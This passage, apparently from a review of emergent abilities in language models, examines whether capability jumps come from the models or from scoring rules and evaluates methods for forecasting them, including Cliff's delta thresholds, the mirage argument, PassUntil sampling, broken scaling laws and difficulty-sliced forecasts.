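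Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, applied a threshold of this kind to emotional support. Models held short conversations with a simulated user in distress, and a language model rated the replies on traits including emotional calibration, meaning how well the reply's tone matched the user's state. The researchers had predicted that this trait would improve smoothly with size. They compared neighbouring sizes within four model families using Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a randomly chosen rating of the larger model beats one of the smaller model, minus the probability of the reverse. They counted 0.5 or more as emergence. The largest values were 0.91 for both Qwen3.5 and Gemini 2.5, 0.61 for Claude 4.5 and 0.53 for GPT-5.4, so all four families passed, and the researchers declared their prediction "definitively falsified".

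That conclusion doesn't follow, because Cliff's delta measures how cleanly two sets of ratings separate, and steady improvement can separate them as well as a leap can. If ratings are normally distributed with equal spread, a delta of 0.5 corresponds to a difference of about 0.95 standard deviations. A family that improved by exactly one standard deviation at every size would have a delta of 0.52 at every step, and each step would count as "emergence". If a model were added halfway between each pair, the deltas would drop to 0.28 and no step would count. For three of the families, the deltas can't be divided by the difference in compute, because the sizes are product tiers such as nano and mini or Haiku and Sonnet.

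Other details weaken the result further. Huang and colleagues had expected jumps in a different trait, holding back unwanted advice, but none of the four steps they examined for it reached the threshold of 0.5. They describe the jumps they found in emotional calibration as exploratory. Their examples of these jumps include a delta of 0.37 between GPT-5.4 nano and mini and one of 0.05 between Claude Haiku and Sonnet. Both are below the threshold and hard to reconcile with the maxima they report elsewhere. Their methods section also sets a stricter standard for strong emergence, which requires three separate tests for a break in the curve to agree.

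One of those tests fits a broken scaling law, a curve whose slope can change. The authors acknowledge that this would be the natural choice for their data, but it needs at least five models and their Qwen3.5 ladder has three (4, 9 and 27 billion parameters). They instead fitted a straight line on logarithmic axes and took its imperfect fit on most traits as a sign of jumps, which is very weak evidence with only three points. The study shows that larger models in these families often got clearly better ratings than the next size down, but it doesn't show whether the improvement was abrupt.

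### Locating gains and predicting them

Local slopes can show where gains occur. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) plots accuracy against perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss. On six BIG-Bench tasks chosen for their breakthrough pattern, accuracy rose steeply once perplexity on held-out text fell below 8, a loss of about 2.1. On twelve tasks chosen for a linear pattern, it rose gradually. The choice of tasks guarantees the difference in shape, but the location of the steep rise shows the level of general language modelling at which the breakthrough tasks began to improve quickly.

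A slope or a breakthrough score measures only how sharp a rise is, and Schaeffer and colleagues list sharpness and unpredictability as two distinct properties in the usual account of emergence. The steepest step on the invented ladder is the last one, where the ten-token score rises from 0.279 to 0.539. A developer who had trained only the first four models, and who also measured one-token accuracy, would see its log-odds rise from 0 to 0.62, 1.27 and 1.99. Repeating the last gain gives 2.72 for the fifth model, an accuracy of 0.938. Raising that accuracy to the tenth power gives a forecast ten-token score of 0.53, about 0.01 below the true value. The forecasts that used only the ten-token scores missed by about 0.06.

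## Whether the jump comes from the model or from the scoring rule

On the invented ladder, the ten-token score accelerates only because of the scoring rule. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many published jumps arise the same way. In their account, the models improve smoothly and the researcher's choice of metric makes the improvement look like a jump.

### Smooth loss, sudden score

The argument starts from the loss. Suppose that a family's loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

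loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0

The probability of the correct token is then p = exp(−loss), which rises smoothly towards 1 as the loss falls. The power law is only an illustration, and any smooth decline in loss would work. On the ladder, the one-token loss goes from 0.69 to 0.43, 0.25, 0.13 and 0.06.

The next premise is that many metrics distort p. With all-or-nothing credit for an answer of L tokens, as on the ladder, expected accuracy is about p^L. Token edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. Its expected value is about L(1 − p), which is linear in p. For the five models on the ladder, that gives 5.0, 3.5, 2.2, 1.2 and 0.6 wrong tokens out of ten, a gradual decline with no jump.

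Multiple-choice scoring is harsher still, because a question counts as right only if the correct option gets the highest probability. If the probability on the correct option of a two-option question rises from 0.30 to 0.40, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.60 as models grow, the grades are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The Brier score, which with two options is the squared gap between that probability and 1, falls gradually from 0.49 to 0.36, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.16. Across a whole benchmark, though, these steps produce a sharp rise only if many questions cross 0.5 at about the same model scale. Otherwise, the average score rises gradually.

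The last premise concerns the size of the test. A test with n questions can't record a success rate between 0 and 1/n, so low rates tend to show up as zero. The two smallest models on the ladder succeed on 0.1% and 1.3% of ten-token answers. On a 50-question test, there is a 48% chance that both score zero, in which case the curve looks flat before it rises. The smallest model would need about 10,000 questions to get ten right. Having too few large models can also make the jump look sharper. Without the 10^23 model, the ladder's score would rise from 0.083 to 0.539 in one step.

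The formula p^L also assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. If getting one token right makes the others more likely to be right, p^L exaggerates the bend. In the extreme case, where all ten tokens are right or wrong together, accuracy equals p and the ladder's curve doesn't accelerate. We therefore need data to know how much the scoring rule bends a real curve.

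### Three tests on real models

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the four sizes of GPT-3 that the public could query on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact accuracy, the familiar jump appeared when the answer had four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved gradually with model size. When they generated more test questions, all four models scored above chance even on exact accuracy. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length, as the two formulas imply.

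This is good evidence that earlier tests were too small to detect low success rates. The evidence for smoothness is weaker, because there were only four models and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next, so performance could change abruptly between those two sizes. Edit distance also rewards things other than arithmetic. A model that has learned only that the sum of two four-digit numbers has four or five digits will score better than one that replies with a word. The score may therefore improve gradually over a long stretch in which the model isn't adding at all.

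"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" had to rely on published BIG-Bench results for other model families. It argues that a real emergent ability should appear under every reasonable metric. At most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence when judged by the breakthrough score, and only 4 did in Jason Wei's hand-labelled list. Two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed abilities.

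These counts are less decisive than they appear. Several of the 39 metrics measure gender bias, which no one expects to emerge as an ability. The 92% also depends on how often BIG-Bench tasks use the two metrics. If 90% of tasks used them, about 90% of emergent abilities would appear under them even if the choice of metric made no difference. The remaining 8% appeared under other metrics, which may also be nonlinear. They therefore don't show that some jumps survive a change of metric, although Zhao and colleagues cite them as evidence of this.

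A comparison using Google's LaMDA is more convincing because it holds both the task and the model family fixed. BIG-Bench includes LaMDA's outputs, so the researchers could rescore tasks on which it jumped under multiple-choice grade, using the Brier score instead, and the jumps disappeared. They also warn that with at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, some combinations will look emergent by chance. They put the number of combinations at around a million. The product is closer to 90,000, but the warning still holds.

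Finally, they produced jumps on purpose in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of abilities appearing abruptly. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead measured the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff, it rose sharply. They also trained transformers to classify handwritten characters. Accuracy improved gradually with size when they scored each image separately, but the ability seemed to emerge when they gave credit only for getting every image in a short sequence right. They got similar results with a convolutional network.

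So a scoring rule alone can create a jump, but this doesn't establish that any particular jump in a language model arose this way. Schaeffer and colleagues claim only that "some previously claimed emergent abilities" were mirages. Their tests are strongest as evidence against the claim that the steepness comes from the model. They are weaker evidence on whether anyone could have predicted the rise, because the curves they smoothed were already complete. They also can't rule out that larger models work in a new way, because scoring the same outputs twice doesn't show how the model produced them.

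### When near misses are worthless

A softer metric may explain a jump, but it may not be the metric that matters. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), Barak gives the example of an athlete training to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height the athlete can jump grows steadily, while the chance of clearing the hurdle stays low and then rises sharply. Barak accepts that many abrupt curves become smooth under a different metric, but he doesn't conclude that all emergent abilities are mirages. Many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require a long series of correct steps, and one mistake can ruin everything after it.

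A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a task of 100 independent steps 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. A model that can notice and repair its own mistakes needs less reliable steps. The improvement from 95% to 99.9% looks modest on a test of single steps, but it turns a useless system into a useful one. The all-or-nothing score is the relevant measure for a customer who pays only for complete results.

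Schaeffer and colleagues could accept this. They note that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and say they know of no studies on whether human judgement has thresholds. Both sides agree that the hard score rises steeply and the soft one doesn't.

Barak's more serious challenge is that researchers often don't know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts, especially before any model has solved it. On the ladder, the parts are known in advance to be ten equally difficult tokens, but nobody has such a list for the proof of a new theorem. A developer could therefore forecast the next model's loss precisely without knowing which tasks it will solve that a model trained with a tenth of the compute can't.

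### Choosing the metric before the results are in

Critics of the mirage argument also object that its proponents chose their smooth metrics after seeing the jumps. Some rescaling will straighten any rising curve, so finding one once the results are in shows little. Benchmark designers chose accuracy for ordinary reasons, before they knew how it would scale, and the jumps still surprised people. These critics think a metric that smooths out a past jump explains little until researchers can use it to predict new results.

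This objection is stronger against edit distance than against the Brier score, which dates from 1950 and was already one of BIG-Bench's metrics. Partial credit is also an ordinary grading practice that has nothing to do with scaling curves. But the critics are right that the proper test is a forecast, and researchers have since made some forecasts.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, kept the ordinary scores and changed only the scale on which they fitted them. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters at Apple. On twelve benchmarks, with a correction for guessing on multiple-choice tests, accuracy Q approximately followed

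−log Q = A / C^α

where C is training compute and A and α are positive constants for each benchmark. They arrived at this formula by looking at data, but the simple model behind the mirage argument implies the same shape. If accuracy is p^L and the loss per token is a power law, then −log accuracy is L times that power law. (At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a power law in model size is also a power law in compute.)

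Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points. On two benchmarks that require an exact match, the error was 2.6 points for TriviaQA (trivia questions) and 5.6 points for GSM8K (school maths problems). An all-or-nothing score can therefore be predictable without being replaced by a smoother one.

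However, Krajewski and colleagues fitted only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. Under that rule, a developer who has trained four models on the ladder would have only two usable scores, 0.083 and 0.279. Extending the formula from those two gives 0.52 for the fifth model, close to the true 0.539. But a developer who had trained only the first three models would have one usable score and no forecast. The method therefore gives no warning during the flat stretch, when a developer most needs one.

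In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) look for a signal in that flat stretch. They give a model an expert's written solution (in their experiments, one from a stronger language model) and measure how well the model predicts each next token, for example by how often the expert's token is among its five most probable. The idea is that a model that can't solve a problem may still be able to predict the steps of a written solution. In one experiment, they used models of 4 to 90 million parameters to predict which of 25 training datasets would produce the best model at 1 billion parameters. Their best measure ranked more than 85% of pairs of datasets correctly, using about a hundred-thousandth of the larger model's compute. Ordinary benchmark scores needed about 10,000 times as much compute as their measure to do as well.

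They also forecast the final accuracy of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on ten multiple-choice benchmarks, using only the first 80,000 of its 1.4 million training steps.

| Basis of the forecast | Average error (percentage points) | Benchmarks on which it was most accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Measure from expert solutions | 2.4 | 5 |
| Loss on general text | 5.9 | 3 |
| Training compute | 5.5 | 2 |

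Patel and colleagues picked the measure for each benchmark using only the early part of training, which answers much of the objection about hindsight. But they had 80 measures to choose from, and none worked best on every benchmark. The forecast also follows one model through training, and they say it is still unknown whether the same regularity holds across model sizes.

Broader evidence is less encouraging. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on laws that predict task performance from pretraining loss. Linear laws fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setting could completely alter the trend. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites this result and concludes that carefully chosen metrics can reduce the irregularity but not eliminate it.

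### Probability on the wrong options

A year after the mirage argument, some of the same researchers identified a problem specific to multiple-choice tests. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) follows individual questions from the model's raw probabilities to the final score. Across five model families and twelve benchmarks, it measures how well a question's score at each stage correlates with training compute.

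The calculation begins with the log probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written. For about 90% of ARC-Challenge questions, this log probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75. The next step keeps only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. After that, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Converting the result into a Brier score made little further difference, but converting it into right-or-wrong accuracy weakened the correlation again. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

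A multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 0.02 and its closest rival 0.01, with the rest going to text that isn't an option. A larger model gives the correct option 0.05 and the rival 0.07. The loss on the correct answer has improved from 3.9 to 3.0, but the larger model picks the wrong option. Scaling laws for the loss describe only the probability of the correct answer, so they aren't enough to predict the score.

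The probabilities a model assigns to the correct and incorrect options tend to rise together as compute increases. But at any given probability for the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones can vary by orders of magnitude. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting each wrong option on each question separately, and leave open whether such forecasts would stay accurate at larger scales.

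This complicates the 2023 argument. The Brier score made LaMDA's jumps disappear in that work, but in the follow-up it does almost nothing to restore the link with compute. A metric can smooth a curve without making it predictable, and the follow-up is entirely about prediction.

It also argues that fluctuations on the wrong options don't cancel out over a whole benchmark, because a shift in probability affects the score only when a wrong option is close enough to win. That argument must be incomplete, since Krajewski and colleagues predicted accuracy on ARC-Challenge to within 0.7 percentage points on average. They used one carefully controlled model family and extrapolated by less than a factor of seven, so a benchmark's average can apparently stay predictable over that range even if many of its questions don't.

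### Jumps that survive a smooth metric

The mirage argument depends on its first premise, that error on the task itself falls smoothly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists research that found sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in networks' internal representations. These transitions happened over time within single training runs, so they don't settle what happens between a small model and a larger one. (Some jumps between models also remain when researchers plot the score against loss instead of compute.)

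Zhao and colleagues tested whether exact-match scoring had created the clusters of successful and failed runs they found among models of the same size. On their addition task, they replaced accuracy with the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer, which varies continuously with the model's probabilities, and the clusters remained. This measure is still harsh, since it depends on a single token, so their MMLU result is more persuasive. For that result, they measured the loss on the answer for the 80 partly reset versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the results formed a single cluster (p < 0.001). In some other settings, clusters appeared in the loss but not in accuracy. The distribution of training loss across 80 seeds, by contrast, had a single smooth peak.

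In another experiment, the clusters matched different ways of doing the task. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules. One rule, which is correct for English, uses the structure of the sentence, and the other is a shortcut based on word order. On test sentences that tell the rules apart, a model scores 100% if it follows the structural rule and 0% if it follows the shortcut. With three layers, most models scored around 70%, which means they applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%. These models are tiny and their language is artificial, but a smoother metric wouldn't remove this kind of change, because the larger models consistently applied one rule and the smaller ones didn't.

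## Fitting curves that are allowed to bend

A second difference uses three models at a time and magnifies their noise. The alternative is to fit two formulas across the ladder, one that can bend and one that can't, and see which better predicts a model left out of both fits. Leaving a model out is essential because the formula that can bend usually includes the straight one as a special case, and when it does, it matches the models used for fitting at least as well.

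### A straight law and a bent one on the ladder

"Straight" only means something on a chosen scale. The formula that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to benchmark accuracy becomes a straight line against log compute if we replace a score y by

F = ln(−ln y)

Here −ln y is the loss on the whole answer, so a straight line in F means this loss falls as a power law. For the ten-token score, the first four models on the invented ladder have F values of 1.94, 1.46, 0.91 and 0.25. F drops by 0.48, then 0.55, then 0.66, so the curve bends downwards and the loss is falling faster than a power law.

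A straight line fitted to those four values forecasts a score of 0.47 for the fifth model. A parabola forecasts 0.55, which is much closer to the true score of 0.539. A straight line through only the last two models also came fairly close, at 0.52, because a gentle bend hardly matters over a short distance.

Those forecasts use exact scores. Suppose we know the smallest model's score exactly and test the other three on 250 questions each. Sampling error then adds about 0.03 to the error of the straight forecast and 0.08 to that of the bent one, and both typically miss by about 0.08. The bent law is closer to the truth, but the noise from estimating its extra constant cancels the gain in accuracy. In practice, the smallest model would probably get no questions right, and F is undefined for a score of zero.

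### Sampling until a model succeeds

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured success rates that would often show as zero if each question were asked only once. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until r of them are right, records the number of attempts, K, and estimates the success rate as r/K. They set r to 1 or 2 and capped the number of attempts at 100,000 on most tasks.

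They prove that r/K is the maximum-likelihood estimate, but it is biased upward. If sampling stops at the first success (r = 1) and the true success rate is 0.1%, the estimate averages about 0.7%, because a lucky early success makes it very high. At a true rate of 50% it averages 69%, so the proportional bias shrinks as the success rate rises along a scaling curve. Using (r − 1)/(K − 1) removes the bias but requires at least two successes.

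Very low success rates also make lucky guesses matter more. In Emoji Movie, a BIG-Bench task of naming films from strings of emoji, some titles are common words such as "it", which a weak model sometimes produces by chance. Hu and colleagues removed nine such questions out of 50. They also restricted the method to tasks where guessing scores about zero, which excludes multiple-choice tasks.

They then derived a law for the success rate P of a model with N parameters:

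P ≈ exp(−cN^(−α)), or ln(−ln P) = ln c − α ln N

This is the same straight line, with model size in place of compute. The derivation assumes that one correct answer is far more likely than any other, that a large enough model would get every token right, and that the loss on every token falls with the same exponent.

To test the law, they trained models of seven sizes, from 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, once on code and once on a mixture of code and text. They fitted the law to the six smaller models and used it to forecast the largest one's performance. One version fitted the average score. The other fitted each question separately, using the loss on the correct answer to help with questions small models almost never solved.

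| Task and training data | Actual success rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast from separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, mixture | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, mixture | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie, mixture | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The first row is the paper's headline result, a relative error of 0.05%. An error that small is probably partly luck, since the same method was 3% too high on the same task with the other training data and 19% too high on Emoji Movie. The target model also used only 2.5 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. Still, these are real forecasts at success rates that an ordinary test would often record as zero, and Emoji Movie was a standard example of emergence.

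### Accelerated emergence

Hu and colleagues used their scaling law to define a stricter kind of emergence. A task follows the law if F is a straight line against log N. Growth is slower than the law predicts if F is convex, and faster if F is concave. They called the faster case accelerated emergence.

If a model scores p on one token and p^L on an answer of L independent tokens, F for the longer answer is F for the single token plus ln L. Requiring a longer exact match moves the curve up without bending it, so using F removes the effect of answer length on curvature. That effect produced all the acceleration in the ladder's raw ten-token score.

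But the definition doesn't remove the need to choose a reference law. One-token accuracy on the ladder counts as accelerated emergence even though it gains less with each tenfold increase in compute. So does every logistic curve from 0 to 1, because all such curves are concave in F. A researcher who expected log-odds to rise in a straight line would see nothing unusual in these curves.

The evidence for accelerated emergence comes from eight BIG-Bench tasks that require a model to pick up an odd rule from four examples. In one, the model must rewrite 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. F was concave on five of the eight tasks. On the other three, the smallest one or two models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts, so there were too few points to judge. Each task had only 20 questions.

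One popular explanation for emergence is that hard tasks need many steps. Hu and colleagues proved that this can't explain a concave F if each step follows their law. The loss on the whole task is then the sum of the losses on the steps. The fast-improving steps drive early progress, but eventually most of the remaining loss comes from the slowest-improving step and growth slows, so F is convex.

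They proposed instead that a network contains several circuits, parts that can each solve the task in a different way, and that success depends on the best one. If each circuit follows a straight line in F, the task follows the lowest line at each model size, so its curve is concave. Suppose one circuit has F = 1.9 − 0.2x and another has F = 2.9 − 0.7x, where x counts tenfold increases in model size. The first is better until x = 2, and the success rates at x = 0, 1 and 2 are 0.1%, 0.4% and 1.1%. These three scores give no sign of the second circuit, so extending their trend predicts 5% at x = 4, but by then the second circuit succeeds 33% of the time.

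The hypothesis is plausible, but the test was weak. Hu and colleagues found that a smooth blend of two circuits fitted the data better than a straight line. But the blend has four constants to the line's two, and they had at most seven models and held none out. They concede that they only fitted the emerging tasks and did not predict them, that they tested no model near 10 billion parameters, and that their support for the circuits is "superficial".

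A mixture of easy and hard questions can also bend F. Suppose c is 2 for half the questions in a test and 20 for the rest, and every question follows the law with the same exponent. F should fall by 0.69 each time N^(−α) halves. But when F is calculated from the average score, it falls by 0.46, 0.36, 0.34, 0.45 and then 0.57 over five successive halvings. A researcher who had only the last few models would report accelerated emergence, though none of the individual questions shows it. Hu and colleagues fitted the average on these eight tasks because each task tests a single skill, so its questions might not vary much in difficulty. That is an assumption, though it seems reasonable for rewriting dates.

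### Power laws with breaks

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, had already proposed a more flexible formula, which they borrowed from astrophysics. It joins several power laws smoothly at points they call breaks. With a single break, it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d₁)^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

Here y is usually an error or a loss, and x is compute, model size, the amount of training data or some other measure of scale. The constants have the following meanings:

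- a is the limit that y approaches as x grows.
- b sets the height of the curve.
- c₀ is the steepness of the first segment on logarithmic axes. It is zero if the curve starts with a flat stretch of random guessing.
- d₁ is the value of x at the break.
- c₁ is the change in steepness at the break, so the second segment has steepness c₀ + c₁.
- f₁ sets how gradual the break is, and smaller values make it sharper.

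Each further break multiplies the formula by another factor with its own c, d and f, so a law with n breaks has 3 + 3n constants, or six for one break and nine for two. Most open model families have only three to five sizes, which is too few to fit one break even if no model is held out. Hu and colleagues' seven sizes are one more than the number of constants in a law with one break.

Prior knowledge can reduce the number of constants to fit. If an error rate starts flat at the level of random guessing and should eventually reach zero, then a, b and c₀ are known and only three constants remain. On the invented ladder, the error rate on the ten-token task starts near 1. Passing the one-break law through the second, third and fourth models gives a score of 0.50 for the fifth, which is 0.04 too low. It also puts a break at about 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, although the invented models' one-token accuracy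 rises smoothly there. A fitted value of d₁ shows where the formula bends and is not evidence of an event inside the network.

Caballero and colleagues point out that the formula can fit any smooth curve if it has enough breaks. Because a close fit therefore proves little, they judged the formula by how well it extrapolates. They compared it with four other formulas on an existing collection of scaling curves, mostly plotted against the amount of training data. It extrapolated best on 69% of the 72 image tasks and 75% of the 20 language tasks.

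A later comparison is less favourable. In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the same formulas on more data and compared them with a neural network they had trained on 1.6 million artificial curves. The table shows typical errors on the unseen part of each curve, where 0.04 means an error of roughly 4%.

| Type of curve | Flat start, then a power law | Broken law | Trained network |
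|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.042 | 0.041 | 0.028 |
| Language tasks | 0.025 | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| Curves that fall, rise and fall again | 0.091 | 0.047 | 0.034 |
| Training of many language models | 0.041 | 0.100 | 0.027 |

The broken law is clearly better than the flat-start law on curves that change direction, because the flat-start law can't represent them. On the large set of language models in the last row, the broken law did worse than all four simpler formulas that Lee and colleagues tried. On the image tasks it is barely ahead on average, although it gave the best forecast far more often in the earlier comparison. A formula that can bend anywhere will sometimes bend in the wrong place, and when errors are averaged, a few large ones cancel out many small gains.

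To give a warning, the formula must predict a break before any model has reached it. Caballero and colleagues tested this on four-digit addition, training small transformers on different numbers of examples and averaging more than 1,000 runs at each training-set size. The break came at about 415 examples. They could extrapolate the curve accurately only when the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, 1.7 times as many as at the break.

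The formula explains much of this. Halfway to a break that adds 3 to the steepness, a gradual transition (f₁ = 1) has already cut the error by 70%, while a sharp one (f₁ = 0.1) has cut it by only 0.03%. If the error rate starts at 90%, it would take over a million questions to make the standard error as small as that 0.03% change. So the formula can reveal a gradual improvement early, but a sharp jump is practically undetectable until it happens.

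Lee and colleagues treat new breaks as too hard to predict. If a curve is still falling where the data end, their trained network extends the same trend. They also note that a flat stretch is ambiguous, because the curve may have reached its limit or may be about to drop.

### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

A flat average can hide scores moving in opposite directions, and that movement might warn of a jump. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, looked for it in 56 open models on multiple-choice benchmarks. They scored each answer with a variant of the Brier score that ignores how a model splits probability among the wrong options, and reversed its sign so that higher is better. They then grouped the questions by the average score of the models below the jump.

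On six benchmarks with a jump, including MMLU and BIG-Bench arithmetic, performance on hard questions fell with scale and later recovered, in a U shape. Performance on easy questions rose, fell, and then rose again and kept rising. At scales below the jump, the two trends roughly cancelled, so the average stayed flat. The average began to rise sharply at about the point where performance on easy questions began its second rise.

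Three sizes of Pythia, a family of models trained on the same text in the same order, show both patterns. When the models were asked what is made from cacao seeds, the probability of "chocolate" rose from 0.37 in the 70-million-parameter model to 0.71 in the 160-million model, then fell to 0.32 in the 1-billion model. When they were asked what changes when light reflects from a smooth surface, the probability of the correct answer, "none of these", fell from 0.11 to 0.02 and then rose to 0.18 across the same three sizes.

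Wu and Lo suggest that hard questions contain a distraction that models first learn to follow and later learn to ignore. On one question about where heat "doesn't flow", small models tended to choose the option that would be right without the "doesn't". For easy questions, they point to double descent, a known pattern in which test error falls, rises and falls again as networks grow. Both explanations fit the curves, but no direct evidence from inside these models supports either one.

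The sorting may have produced part of the pattern, because the same models were used to identify the easy questions and to plot the early part of each curve. If small models become more confident but not more knowledgeable as they grow, and they share some guessing habits, then questions where the shared guess happens to be right will count as easy. Scores on those questions will rise with confidence, and scores on the rest will fall. This could account for the first half of both curves, though not for the later reversals. Sorting the questions with one set of models and plotting the scores of another would distinguish this effect from a real pattern.

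The pattern also depends on the metric. When Wu and Lo used plain accuracy, scores on the hardest questions dropped to near zero and stayed there instead of forming a U. They found no opposing trends on three benchmarks where performance improves steadily, including ARC and HellaSwag.

Their forecasting procedure, Slice-and-Sandwich, uses only models below the jump:

1. Divide the questions into easy, medium and hard groups.
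2. Fit the easy group's scores against log compute with a fifth-degree polynomial, and the hard group's with a parabola.
3. Extend both curves to larger models and average them.
4. Convert the average into accuracy, using a straight-line relation fitted to the small models.

Wu and Lo compared Slice-and-Sandwich with an S-curve fitted directly to accuracy. On MMLU, Slice-and-Sandwich forecast the rise and the S-curve missed it. On arithmetic, the S-curve gave a decent forecast but missed the acceleration. On a BIG-Bench test of analogies, the S-curve stayed flat, while Slice-and-Sandwich forecast a rise that was somewhat too large.

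These results are encouraging, but Wu and Lo chose the threshold for each benchmark by eye from the full accuracy curve, including the models beyond the jump. The threshold was about 3 × 10^22 FLOP for MMLU and about 6 × 10^22 for arithmetic. The fit therefore used every model up to the point where accuracy began to rise, which a developer working in real time wouldn't know. When they stopped the MMLU fit at 2 × 10^22 FLOP, the fifth-degree polynomial failed. A third-degree polynomial worked with the earlier cutoff but was too flat on Persian-QA, a test of questions in Persian. Polynomials of higher degree than they originally chose also forecast poorly.

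A parabola fitted to scores that have fallen and levelled off must turn upwards, so the forecast rise comes partly from the choice of curve. Wu and Lo tried the procedure on benchmarks already known to jump. Measuring its false-alarm rate would require running it on many benchmarks where scores were flat at first, including some where they stayed flat.

### Curved residuals and a missing variable

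Splitting questions by difficulty adds a variable that the average leaves out. A training variable can also be missing. In *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) found a bend in the loss itself that depends on such a variable.

They wanted to know whether language models could run on chips that save energy by working at a low voltage, which causes errors. They simulated these errors by setting random blocks of four numbers to zero, with probability p, in the network's main matrix multiplications. They trained 16 sizes of model, from 7.9 to 930 million parameters, at 17 fault rates between 0 and 0.2. With several training lengths and two random seeds for each combination, they had about 100 runs per fault rate, far more than a benchmark ladder offers.

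The standard law, with one power of model size and one power of training data, fitted the fault-free models well. With faults, the residuals formed a clear curve when plotted against model size. McCourt and colleagues therefore added a term to the part of the loss that depends on size:

L_N = exp(α₀ − α₁n − α₂n²), where n = ln(N/N₀)

N₀ is a fixed reference size of 40 million parameters. If α₂ is zero, the formula is an ordinary power law. If α₂ is positive, the loss falls faster than a power law as models grow, which is also what a concave F means. α₂ was set to zero for the fault-free models and fitted freely for the others, where it tended to grow with the fault rate.

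To see what the bend means in practice, they calculated η, the size of a fault-free model with the same loss as a faulty model of size N. Within the range they measured,

ln(η/N) = −c₀ − c₁n + c₂n²

where c₂ is α₂ divided by the fault-free value of α₁. Without the curvature term, models with faults would keep losing ground as they grew. With it, they lose ground up to a certain size and then start to recover. McCourt and colleagues interpret the recovery as a sign that larger models learn an efficient error-correcting code, a way of storing information so that damage to one part can be repaired from the rest. The loss curves are compatible with that, but they don't reveal the mechanism.

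The bend looks well supported. It also appeared when McCourt and colleagues subtracted the effect of training data and plotted the remaining loss directly. When they refitted the law to 1,500 random resamples of the runs, α₂ was almost uncorrelated with the other constants, so it wasn't just compensating for an error in one of them. However, the data have a gap, because the six largest model sizes had at most 20 training tokens per parameter, while smaller ones had up to 320. They also added the term after seeing the residuals and didn't test it on held-out larger models.

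Anyone who fitted the standard law to these models without knowing about the faults would see the large models improve faster than expected and might mistake this for a new ability. The fault rate is an unusual variable, but others are common. McCourt and colleagues report that better methods of tuning the training settings slightly improved their large models but made the results depart systematically from the usual scaling law, so they went back to simpler settings. A developer who tunes the largest model on a benchmark ladder most carefully could create a bend in the same way.

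McCourt and colleagues' runs stop at about a billion parameters, and the parabola can't continue forever, since it would eventually imply that a faulty model is better than a perfect one. If faults raise the lowest loss a model can reach, the useful fraction η/N will eventually collapse towards zero, but if they don't raise it much, the fraction may level off. The researchers estimate that extending the experiment far enough to find out would take around 10^26 FLOP.

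## Surprise, or the residual from a scaling law fitted in advance

McCourt and colleagues found their bend in the residuals of models they had used in the fit. A surprise residual belongs to a model that the fit left out, ideally one trained after the researchers had fixed the law. It is

S = (y − ŷ) / SE

where y is the observed score, ŷ is the forecast and SE is the standard error of the difference between them.

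Leaving the model out of the fit matters because including it moves the line towards its score and shrinks its residual. A straight line fitted to the first four ten-token scores on the invented ladder forecasts 0.32 for the fifth model. The true score is 0.54, so the residual is +0.22. Fitting the line to all five models moves its value for the fifth 60% of the way from 0.32 to 0.54, which reduces the residual to +0.09.

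### How the error of a forecast grows

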